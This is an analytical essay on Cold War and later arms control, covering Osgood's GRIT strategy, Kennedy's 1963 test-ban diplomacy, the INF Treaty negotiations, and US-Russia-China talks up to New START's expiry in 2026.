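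The state that goes first begins by publicly announcing a policy of reducing tension. It names a small step, says when it will take it, and takes it on time whatever the rival has done meanwhile. It invites the rival to respond but does not demand a particular response, because Osgood expected a tense rival to see a specific demand as asking too much (Bunn 2023, *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*). If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the first state keeps taking small steps for a considerable time. If the rival does something hostile, the first state responds firmly enough to show that it has not weakened, but not so harshly that the process ends. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so that it still has protection if it is wrong about the rival. GRIT therefore differs from unilateral disarmament, which Horowitz defined in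 *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment.

Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state should also mix scientific, economic and cultural steps with military ones, and its rival should not be able to predict the next step.

Each step has to be small and reversible enough to keep the state safe but large and indisputable enough to convince the rival, as Bunn put it in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). These requirements conflict because a step that is safe to take is also easy for an insincere government to copy. Osgood relied on repetition to overcome this. Suppose an analyst again starts with a probability of 0.3 that the rival is sincere, and that sincere rivals take a given small step 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 60 percent. One step raises the probability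 to only 0.39, but five raise it to 0.76, about as far as scrapping tanks did in the earlier example. This calculation assumes that each step is independent evidence, but an insincere government that has paused its tests four times will probably pause them a fifth. Steps of different kinds are harder to fake together, which supports Osgood's rule about variety.

### Norman Cousins's visits to Khrushchev

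The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a nuclear test ban since 1958, and inspection was the main obstacle. The Americans believed that instruments alone could not distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. Khrushchev believed that inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman put this fear at the centre of their model. A treaty that left out underground tests would have avoided the problem, and the United States had suggested one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. But Khrushchev rejected a partial ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

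After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy proposing an end to all nuclear tests and a non-aggression treaty between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. In *Norman Cousins*, Kuznick (2023) calls Kennedy's answer lukewarm. Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, a leading American group against nuclear testing, was about to visit Moscow at the request of Pope John XXIII. Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the United States wanted peaceful relations and a test ban.

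Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December. Wittner recounts in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about testing. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year because he thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying so, and the Americans asked for eight to ten. Khrushchev felt betrayed. Kennedy had authorised his chief arms control official to settle for five, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three.

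Cousins went back in April, after another long meeting with Kennedy, and spent six hours with Khrushchev at his country retreat. Cousins found him angry and suspicious. By the end Khrushchev had accepted that the dispute over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding", but he said the next move was up to Kennedy. On 30 April Cousins wrote to Kennedy proposing a speech that would change the context of the negotiations. Kennedy liked the idea, and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, drew on a draft from Cousins.

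### The American University speech and what followed

Kennedy and Sorensen hid the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until shortly before the speech, because they feared officials would insist on the usual threats and boasts. Bostdorff and Ferris (2014), in *John F. Kennedy at American University*, compared the drafts and found that the two men had softened several lines about Moscow. The first draft quoted Khrushchev as an example of false Soviet beliefs about America, while the final version blamed unnamed "propagandists". "The Soviet drive" to impose a system on other countries became "the Communist drive". Kennedy and Sorensen also added explicit reassurances for Western Europe and West Berlin.

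In his *American University Commencement* address of 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union as well as hope for a better one from Moscow. He praised Russian achievements in science, industry and culture, and recalled that at least 20 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War. He said that the two countries had never fought each other and that both would be the main targets in a total war. American diplomats, he added, had instructions to avoid "unnecessary irritants and purely rhetorical hostility". But he also called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed the Communist drive for most of the world's tension.

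Near the end, Kennedy announced that talks on a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge left American underground testing untouched, and Kennedy could withdraw it at any time. But it went against the advice of his senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued in April for an energetic test programme "in all environments". According to Bowen's theory, a leader who defies his own military in this way should be unusually believable.

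The Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and the newspapers *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. On 15 June Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. He probably gave up little, since missiles were already replacing bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington for use in a crisis.

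In East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspection as a cover for spying and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspectors. He also asked for a non-aggression pact. When the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July, they first proposed a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspection and would accept only the partial ban. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it in September. On 17 October the United Nations General Assembly, with both superpowers in favour, passed a resolution calling on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. This became a treaty obligation only with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

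### Etzioni's experiment and the other explanations

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this episode "The Kennedy Experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that suspicion had itself become an obstacle to negotiation, and that governments could reduce it with gestures of little military value before they tried to settle anything important. His evidence was largely the order of events. The Soviet Union reciprocated American gestures, relations improved, and the improvement slowed when Washington stopped making gestures.

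Kennedy probably was not deliberately following Osgood. Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center article that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, found it listed as a gift in the guide to his papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. Kennedy might have used the method without knowing its name, but Osgood's rules required planning a series of steps and continuing to take them.

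Several of the Soviet responses had begun before Kennedy spoke, which is a bigger difficulty for Etzioni. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed on the Moscow talks in private letters that spring, so the speech only announced the talks. Kennedy also mentioned the hotline as already proposed. Most important, Bostdorff and Ferris report later evidence that Khrushchev had decided to accept a partial ban before 10 June but had not yet told Kennedy. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, describes the partial ban as a position the Western powers had long favoured. Khrushchev therefore accepted this Western position but refused the comprehensive ban that Kennedy had asked for in the speech. If the speech had made him trust American intentions, he should have become more willing to admit inspectors, but he became less willing.

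The missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement but did not determine what kind. Their talks failed again in January 1963, when the memory of the crisis was still fresh.

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing explains the timing better. China was working on a bomb and opposed a test ban. In July the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at about the time Harriman was negotiating there. The British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, had said in June that a test ban would depend on how the Soviet talks with China went. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on an emotional subject. Kennedy hoped for joint action against the Chinese programme and had Harriman find out whether Moscow would consider it. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints and said that China would be "more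 restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

Public fear of fallout helps explain why the treaty banned some tests and not others. The superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and American women were protesting because scientists had found radioactive strontium in breast milk. Khrushchev believed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would satisfy world opinion.

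The two militaries also gave up little under the treaty. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had advised in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government ran an "aggressive" underground test programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, underground testing continued for three more decades.

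The speech can therefore explain the Soviet publicity and some of the better mood, and perhaps also why Khrushchev revealed his decision when he did. He had lost face over Cuba, and his generals and the Chinese were ready to accuse him of weakness. A respectful speech by the American president, which he told Harriman was the best since Roosevelt, could have made it easier to announce a concession. Burr and Montford credit both the private letters and the speech with breaking the ice. This seems right, but the letters came first, and Kennedy gave the speech partly because Cousins had brought back a private message that Khrushchev was waiting for him to move.

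Etzioni thought the process stalled that autumn because public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and Kennedy did not want further deals before an election year. The Soviets had begun to offer their own initiatives, and Washington risked losing control of the pace because it had to match them or spoil the new mood.

Bunn points out that the stall did not last. Over the following months, the two governments announced parallel cuts in military spending, production of material for nuclear weapons, and forces in Central Europe. They consulted informally before each announcement, but neither verified the other's cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Bunn also cites 1991, when President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy most of them.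 The Soviet Union and then Russia made similar cuts, and together these were the fastest nuclear reduction ever. But the Soviet state was collapsing and both governments feared losing track of its weapons, so they might have done much the same without any theory of reciprocity.

### Laboratory and statistical evidence

Psychologists have tested parts of GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to exploit the other. Typically, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both exploit. If only one exploits, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. On any single turn, a player earns more by exploiting, whatever the other does. In the 1970s and 1980s, Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues had students play many turns, usually against a partner whose moves the researchers had programmed. This partner might announce that it was about to cooperate,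 do so, retaliate if the student exploited it, and then offer to cooperate again. The students generally cooperated more when the partner announced its intentions and acted on them. Lindskold concluded in a 1978 review that the research supported most of Osgood's rules. Supporters of GRIT still rely on this work, as Marc Pilisuk does in the Basel Peace Office's *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022).

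These experiments are good evidence that a kept promise can build trust between strangers. But the students were playing for small stakes, could see exactly what their partner had done on each turn, and had no generals or allies to satisfy.

For evidence about governments, Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used three collections of events data, in which coders read news reports and score each act or statement by how friendly or hostile it is. They then applied vector autoregression, a method that predicts each country's behaviour from the recent past of all of them. In a simplified version, the equation for American behaviour toward the Soviet Union is

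*U*(*t*) = *a* + *bU*(*t* − 1) + *cS*(*t* − 1) + *dC*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

*U*(*t*) is how cooperative the United States is toward the Soviet Union in month *t*. *S* is Soviet behaviour toward the United States, *C* is Chinese behaviour, *a* is a constant and *e* is the part of *U*(*t*) that the equation doesn't predict. *b* measures routine, the tendency of a bureaucracy to do what it did last month, *c* measures reciprocity, and *d* measures the reaction to China. If *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2, a Soviet gesture worth 10 points adds 2 points to American cooperation the next month and, through routine, another 1.2 the month after. A rival whose behaviour is mostly routine will respond only weakly to a single gesture, which supports Osgood's advice to keep making gestures.

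Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found that all three powers' behaviour was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. They describe relations as improving by two steps forward and one step back. They also followed six cooperative initiatives in detail, from Zhou Enlai's overture at the Bandung conference in 1955 to Gorbachev's speech at Vladivostok in 1986. The six did not include Kennedy's speech, so the case studies do not retest Etzioni's example.

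The study has a large advantage over the story of 1963 because it covers four decades, including periods when gestures led to nothing. But a pattern of response does not prove that one act caused the next, since both governments may be reacting to a third event. The scores also put words and deeds on a single scale, so the results cannot show how much a friendly statement achieves without an act behind it. A method that looks for responses after a fixed delay may also miss the response of a government that waits for a convenient moment. *Timing is Everything* (2025), for example, opens with President Joe Biden's promise to answer an attack on American forces at a time of his choosing.

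Later work suggests that reciprocity alone is not enough for lasting cooperation, since two states can return each other's hostility as consistently as their friendliness and remain enemies. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, used the same method on 12 pairs of states. They found reciprocity in nearly every pair with a sustained conflict and in most of the others, but it did not predict which pairs would become more cooperative over the long run.

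### Where the strategy breaks down

A rival may ignore a step that is too small to matter. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to carry out missile tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris. Scores of countries joined the pledge, but by June 2023 Russia and China had not. A larger step can also fail if the rival cannot verify it, as happened with Khrushchev's troop cuts of January 1958.

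Larger steps also make cheating more tempting, a danger Bidgood takes from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler. Suppose a rival gains 1, 2, 4 and 8 points by matching four successive steps, but can exploit any step for double its value, which ends the process. The rival gets 2 points by exploiting the first step, 15 by matching all four, and 23 by matching three and exploiting the last. A patient cheat will therefore behave exactly like a sincere partner until the largest step. In 1980 Osgood expanded his rules to ten and put much more weight on protecting the state that moves first if the rival defects. This makes the strategy safer but limits how far small steps can go before the two sides need a verifiable treaty.

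A rival may also take a conciliatory step for weakness, as the deterrence model predicts. *Don't Look Back in Anger* traces part of the problem to disagreements about history. If each side believes that the other started the conflict, each will see compromise as backing down to a bully and will expect an apology rather than offer one. In *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility*, Brandt, Colaresi and Freeman (2008) found that more peaceful Jewish public opinion in Israel led to more Palestinian hostility within the same month. This is the opposite of what simple reciprocity would predict, though it is not a test of GRIT, because shifts in public opinion are not deliberate initiatives. Kennedy was less likely to look weak in 1963 because he had recently forced Khrushchev to take his missiles out of Cuba.

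Allies can block a step that the rival would welcome. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained to McNamara that Washington had not consulted him about the test ban, and feared that East Germany's signature would imply Western recognition of its government. French President Charles de Gaulle refused to sign even after Kennedy hinted that the United States might help France do without atmospheric tests. The non-aggression pact that Khrushchev wanted raised the same objections more strongly, because it might have seemed to accept the division of Germany. Harriman and Hailsham told the Soviets they would have to consult their allies first, and the treaty went ahead without the pact.

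## Threatened arms build-ups as bargaining leverage

Kennedy tried to make an agreement look more attractive to the Soviet Union. A government can also make having no agreement look worse, by threatening to build weapons that would leave its rival less secure. Suppose a rival values the deal on offer at 3 and having no deal at 4, so it refuses. If the other side announces a build-up that would lower the value of having no deal to 2, and the rival believes it, the rival should accept the same terms. But if the rival can restore the 4 with a build-up of its own, it will refuse again, and both sides will have paid for weapons without changing the outcome.

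Whether the rival answers the build-up depends partly on the cost. If answering costs 0.5, the rival ends up with 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get by signing. If answering costs 1.5, it ends up with 2.5 and should sign. For the threat to work, the rival must also believe that the weapons will arrive. If it sees only a 40 percent chance of that, having no deal is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, and it does better to wait. In this example, the threat works only if the rival puts the chance above 50 percent.

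The same rival might sign without any build-up if it came to value the deal more. It might value the deal at 3 because it sees an even chance that the other side will keep to the terms, which would be worth 5, or exploit them, which would be worth 1. Reassurance that raised the perceived chance of compliance to 80 percent would make the deal worth 4.2. A new leader who badly needed to save money might also value the deal more, whatever the other side said or built. So when a treaty follows a threatened build-up, historians have to work out which of these values changed. They have tried hardest with the dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe, because both governments' records of it are unusually open.

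### The missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1984

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet defence-industry official, later said the defence minister and a few party secretaries had made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from the missile designers and factories.

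NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. It would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and in the meantime the United States would offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles of this kind. But Vigil (2014), in *Elusive Equality*, stresses how fragile the decision was. The missiles needed host countries, and large protest movements in those countries were trying to keep them out, so Soviet leaders had some reason to think the missiles might never come.

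At his first press conference after taking office in January 1981, Reagan called détente a "one-way street" and said that Soviet leaders claimed the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat" in pursuit of world communism, as Howell (2006) recounts in *The Rhetoric of Presidential Summit Diplomacy*. That November he proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s and similar weapons. Reagan meant it, but the Pentagon regarded it as public relations, according to Hunt and Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*. As American hawks had expected, the Soviets rejected the proposal as one-sided, since they would have given up existing missiles in return for planned ones. An informal compromise that the two chief negotiators worked out in 1982 also failed.

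In private, Reagan was already less confrontational. He told his National Security Council in June 1982 that stark ultimatums would "make it impossible for them to give in", and that he would rather "sit around a table and tell the Russians quietly". A secret directive of January 1983 listed negotiation among the aims of his Soviet policy, along with reversing Soviet expansion and encouraging change inside the Soviet Union. The public heard little of this. On 8 March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 23 March he announced his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Soviet news agency TASS accused him of "bellicose lunatic anti-communism". Foreign Minister Gromyko said that in any tally of evil the American total would be hundreds of times higher.

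In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing everyone on board, and Reagan called it a "crime against humanity". In November NATO carried out its threat when the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and the Soviet Union responded by walking out of the talks.

Reagan changed his tone soon afterwards. According to Hunt and Reynolds, the Soviet alarm over NATO's exercise that November had shocked him. In January 1984 he gave one of his most conciliatory speeches so far, in which he imagined an American couple and a Russian couple meeting and finding that they all cared about family, home and peace, but the deployments continued. Two Soviet leaders, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died within thirteen months of each other, and Reagan asked his wife how he was supposed to get anywhere with the Russians "if they keep dying on me". Secretary of State Shultz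 had already persuaded the Soviets to return to arms control talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power.

### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Two weeks after becoming leader, Gorbachev warned Reagan in a letter that talking "as if in two languages", one for private contacts and one for the public, would damage trust. They met in Geneva that November. In January 1986, Gorbachev put forward a plan to abolish nuclear weapons that included removing medium-range missiles from Europe. But by that autumn the Geneva negotiators were making little progress, and Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in Iceland.

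The balance of missiles still favoured the Soviets. The Los Angeles Times article *Both Sides Look to Reykjavik for Arms Progress* counted 108 Pershing IIs and 128 cruise missiles in Western Europe, each with one warhead, against about 270 SS-20s within range. That made 236 American warheads against about 810 Soviet ones. But the Pershing IIs could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev described them to his advisers as "a gun pressed to our temple". He also told his advisers that without compromise the Soviet Union would face an arms race it could not afford and was bound to lose.

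At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range arsenals and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. He and Reagan agreed to have no medium-range missiles in Europe and to limit each side to 100 elsewhere. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for at least ten more years and to confine work on space weapons to laboratories. Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, called the Soviet proposal "the best we have received in 25 years". Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories", and the meeting ended without a deal.

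SDI was the largest threatened build-up of the period, and at Reykjavik it prevented a treaty. A weapon works as a bargaining chip only if its owner will trade it. Shultz had wanted to keep SDI available to trade, while Defense Secretary Weinberger insisted that it was not negotiable, and Reagan never settled their argument. Reagan saw missile defence as insurance for a world without nuclear weapons and offered to share it, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) also records Gorbachev's adviser Georgy Arbatov telling Nitze that the American position demanded "an exceptional level of trust".

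The Soviets also had leverage. They had agreed to zero in Europe only as part of a package with limits on SDI, so they could use the SS-20s as a bargaining chip against a programme that worried them more. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called this linkage "a major step backward". On 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, privately agreed to let the Americans test SDI anywhere except in space, but decided not to reveal the concession until Washington had defined what it meant by a laboratory. In November Shultz, under orders not to make the ABM Treaty stricter, refused to discuss the subject. The Americans therefore never learned that the Soviets had dropped the position over which Reykjavik had failed.

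On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to "untie the package" and negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. In March the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting inspections at any time and place, and then proposed a stricter system than the United States would allow on its own territory. In April Gorbachev offered Shultz the elimination of shorter-range missiles as well. The Soviets had about 160 of these in service and the Americans had none. Shultz was under instructions to argue for an American right to build some, but Gorbachev said the Soviets wanted "to eliminate these missiles".

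Gorbachev also agreed to include the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, although the treaty would cover only ranges above 500. Marshal Akhromeyev, who usually attended such meetings, was invited only after the talk had moved on to other weapons. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In late May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov and about 150 other senior officers.

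Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Reagan's public language had remained mixed. In May 1987 he assured a conservative friend that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire", and in June he stood at the Berlin Wall and told Gorbachev to tear it down. He took back "evil empire" only in May 1988, when a reporter in Red Square asked him about it and he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". Gorbachev had privately asked for such a statement that March.

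| Date | Words | Weapons | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1979 | NATO announces missiles and offers talks | SS-20s in service; NATO's new missiles only planned | Brezhnev and Carter |
| November 1981 | Reagan offers the zero option amid harsh criticism | NATO's missiles still planned | Reagan has replaced Carter |
| March 1983 | "Evil empire" | Reagan announces SDI | Andropov has replaced Brezhnev |
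| November 1983 | Soviets walk out of the talks | First NATO missiles arrive | No change |
| January 1984 | Reagan's conciliatory speech | Deployment continues | No change; Andropov dies in February |
| October 1986 | Leaders discuss abolition, then part angrily | 236 new NATO missiles in place | Gorbachev has led since March 1985 |
| December 1987 | Leaders sign the treaty, six months after Reagan's Berlin speech | Both sides agree to destroy their missiles | Gorbachev has replaced his defence minister |

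Between late 1983 and early 1985, NATO was deploying its missiles and Reagan was softening his tone. The Soviets returned to the talks but conceded nothing on the missiles. All the large concessions came after Gorbachev took over, most of them in the second and third years of his rule. This order counts against any explanation based on missiles or speeches alone, though one case is not enough to separate causes that built up over time.

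### Did pressure force the concessions?

There is substantial evidence that pressure mattered. Gorbachev feared the Pershing II and said so in private, when he wasn't addressing a foreign audience. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed these missiles, even though many officers opposed including shorter-range missiles. The treaty gave Reagan more than he had asked for in 1981. If NATO had not deployed its missiles, it would have had much less to offer in exchange for the SS-20s.

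Gorbachev also had reason to think that answering an American build-up (restoring the 4, in the example) would cost too much. Hunt and Reynolds cite estimates that the Soviet military was already consuming 20 to 30 percent of the country's output. Even a limited response to SDI would have cost $30 to $40 billion, at a time when the war in Afghanistan was costing $4 billion a year.

But the same missiles had led Andropov to walk out. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington until 1986, thought that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made Moscow prepare for a long confrontation. Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, points out that Soviet military spending never rose to match the American build-up, so it cannot have bankrupted the country, as many of Reagan's admirers suppose it did. He thinks the build-up mattered more because it discredited the Soviet belief, common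 in the 1970s, that history was moving in socialism's favour. This made new ideas easier to argue for in Moscow but did not determine which would win. Knopf also cites specialists who thought the Soviet system could have muddled on for another couple of decades.

The timing of the decisive concession also fits poorly with the pressure argument. By early 1987 Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, so he gave up his leverage against it after his fear of it had eased. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for untying the package in a long memorandum of 25 February. His reasons were mainly about American politics: the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, the right was strong in Washington, and the Soviet Union had less than two years to get anything signed. He said little about Soviet security and did not base his case on SDI.

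### Did Reagan's conciliation make a deal possible?

Knopf gives the best version of this argument. Studies of international crises have found that a "firm-but-fair" approach, in which a state resists pressure but returns cooperation, succeeds more often than bullying or steadily making concessions. Knopf thinks American policy had moved toward such an approach before Gorbachev took power. Officials stopped suggesting that the United States could win a nuclear war, and Reagan began to speak about the danger of one. If Soviet leaders had still believed that Washington wanted only to destroy them, they might not have chosen a reformer, and a reformer would have found it harder to defend deep cuts. Savranskaya and Blanton, who view Reagan less favorably, agree that Gorbachev gained a new sense of trust from the Geneva and Reykjavik summits, where he learned that Reagan really did want to abolish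 nuclear weapons.

Much in the Soviet records does not fit the view that Gorbachev made concessions because Reagan had reassured him. At Reykjavik Gorbachev complained about the "evil empire" speech, three and a half years after Reagan gave it. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook", although he also called the meeting a breakthrough. At the February 1987 session he spoke of "American insolence" and said that the only interest of the United States was power. He concluded that "as difficult as it is to conduct business with the United States", the Soviet Union was "doomed to it", according to the translated notes published by the National Security Archive as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. He might well have hidden any warmth he felt from hard-line colleagues. Even so, the notes show him making concessions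 because he saw no alternative, and he did not claim in them that Reagan had reassured him.

Reagan's turn was also less complete than it looked. Howell studied his statements around the four summits and found that he softened his language but kept his anti-Soviet aims. Reagan argued that mistrust caused the arms race, and that the Soviets should reduce it by respecting human rights, opening their society and leaving Afghanistan. He could therefore speak about peace and trust while demanding much the same changes as before. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article, finds something similar in the parallel START talks on long-range weapons. American officials adopted the term "strategic stability", which had meant that neither side could gain by striking first. They applied it to the heavy Soviet missiles they wanted to cut, but said little about accurate new American weapons that also threatened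 a first strike. The article does not cover the INF Treaty, but it suggests that a cooperative tone is not a reliable sign of generous terms.

Knopf doubts that the "evil empire" label made much difference to Soviet leaders, who thought in terms of power. That seems right for the large decisions. But Gorbachev raised the label during the most important negotiation of the decade and later asked Reagan to withdraw it, so he evidently thought it was politically damaging, perhaps among his critics at home.

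### Gorbachev's aims

The first argument for crediting Gorbachev is that four Soviet leaders faced Reagan and only he made this deal. Vigil argues that American, Soviet and European leaders had all claimed to want equality but defined it differently, and that this had blocked agreement since 1969. Gorbachev broke the deadlock when he stopped pursuing equality. He accepted much larger cuts than the Americans, dropped the demand to count British and French missiles, and gave up the Oka missile against his generals' advice. When Sokolov reminded the Politburo about the British and French weapons, Gorbachev answered that there would be no war with Britain or France. He wanted to end the confrontation so he could reform the economy, and he thought even an unequal treaty would help.

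One objection is that Soviet thinking had changed before Gorbachev. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 which found that a nuclear war in Europe would wreck the Soviet plan of attack. Official doctrine required armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but the planners found that armies could not cover even 50 across a radioactive battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die. The military had also drafted Gorbachev's abolition plan. But none of this reached public policy under Brezhnev, Andropov or Chernenko, because party doctrine required victory. The studies are therefore a better explanation of why some officers could accept the treaty than of why it came in 1987.

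A more serious objection is that Gorbachev's aims depended partly on his circumstances. He held to the package for months after Reykjavik, and gave it up when Reagan's weakness and his own budget made delay look unwise. He would have had less to gain from a deal if there had been no Pershings in Europe, and he could not have signed one with a president who refused to meet him.

### Peace movements

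Huge crowds in Western Europe and the United States demonstrated against the new missiles in the early 1980s, and many Americans supported a "freeze" on both superpowers' nuclear weapons. In April 1982 a National Security Council report called antinuclear feeling "the most important national security opportunity and challenge of this Administration". Knopf credits the movements with getting Washington into arms talks earlier than it had intended and with ending official talk of winnable nuclear wars. Polls partly support him. By 1980 a majority of Americans wanted higher military spending, but from 1983 until Reagan left office more wanted to cut it than to raise it.

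The protesters did not get what they asked for. The missiles arrived on schedule, and the United States never offered a freeze. The protests may even have delayed a settlement, because a Soviet leader who thought they might stop the missiles had a reason to wait, as does the rival who sees a 40 percent chance of a build-up. None of these records proves that Andropov reasoned this way.

Public opinion seems to have influenced Moscow at least as much as Washington. In February 1987 the Soviet Union was resuming nuclear testing after a halt, and the Politburo worried about the reaction in Europe. Yegor Ligachev, a conservative, said that "we would win a lot in public opinion" by giving way on medium-range missiles, without weakening Soviet defences. Gorbachev wanted to "smooth out" the damage from the tests. He also mentioned the Pershings, but the participants spent more time on publicity than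 on military danger.

NATO's missile deployment and Gorbachev's priorities together explain most of the result. The deployment determined what the two sides would trade and gave the Soviets a strong military reason to trade it. Gorbachev's priorities explain why they did so in 1987 and on such unequal terms. Reagan's softer tone and his willingness to meet probably helped Gorbachev defend the policy at home. The "evil empire" phase has the least support as a cause, since the Soviets made no concession while it lasted and were still complaining about it afterwards. The archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, and their contents could change this assessment.

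### Russia and China, 2018 to 2026

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. American officials had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a missile that violated it, and China, which had never been a party, had built hundreds of missiles in the range it banned. Trump said that the United States would build up its arsenal until Russia and China "come to their senses". The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

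New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and the Trump administration wanted China to join its successor. In May 2020 Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that the United States knew how to win arms races and could "spend the adversary into oblivion" if it had to. In June he put Chinese flags beside empty chairs at talks with Russia in Vienna and published a photograph of them. A Chinese official, Fu Cong, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. China then had perhaps 300 warheads and the United States several thousand. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) still lists China's smaller arsenal among the reasons for its reluctance.

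China made no concessions in response to the threat. Russia did offer in October 2020 to freeze all warheads for a year if Washington extended New START, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze. President Biden extended the treaty for five years in early 2021 without further conditions. In February 2023, a year into his invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The suspension ended data exchanges and any prospect of renewed inspections, though he said Russia would respect the treaty's limits.

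In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but eventually turned it down, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a future agreement.

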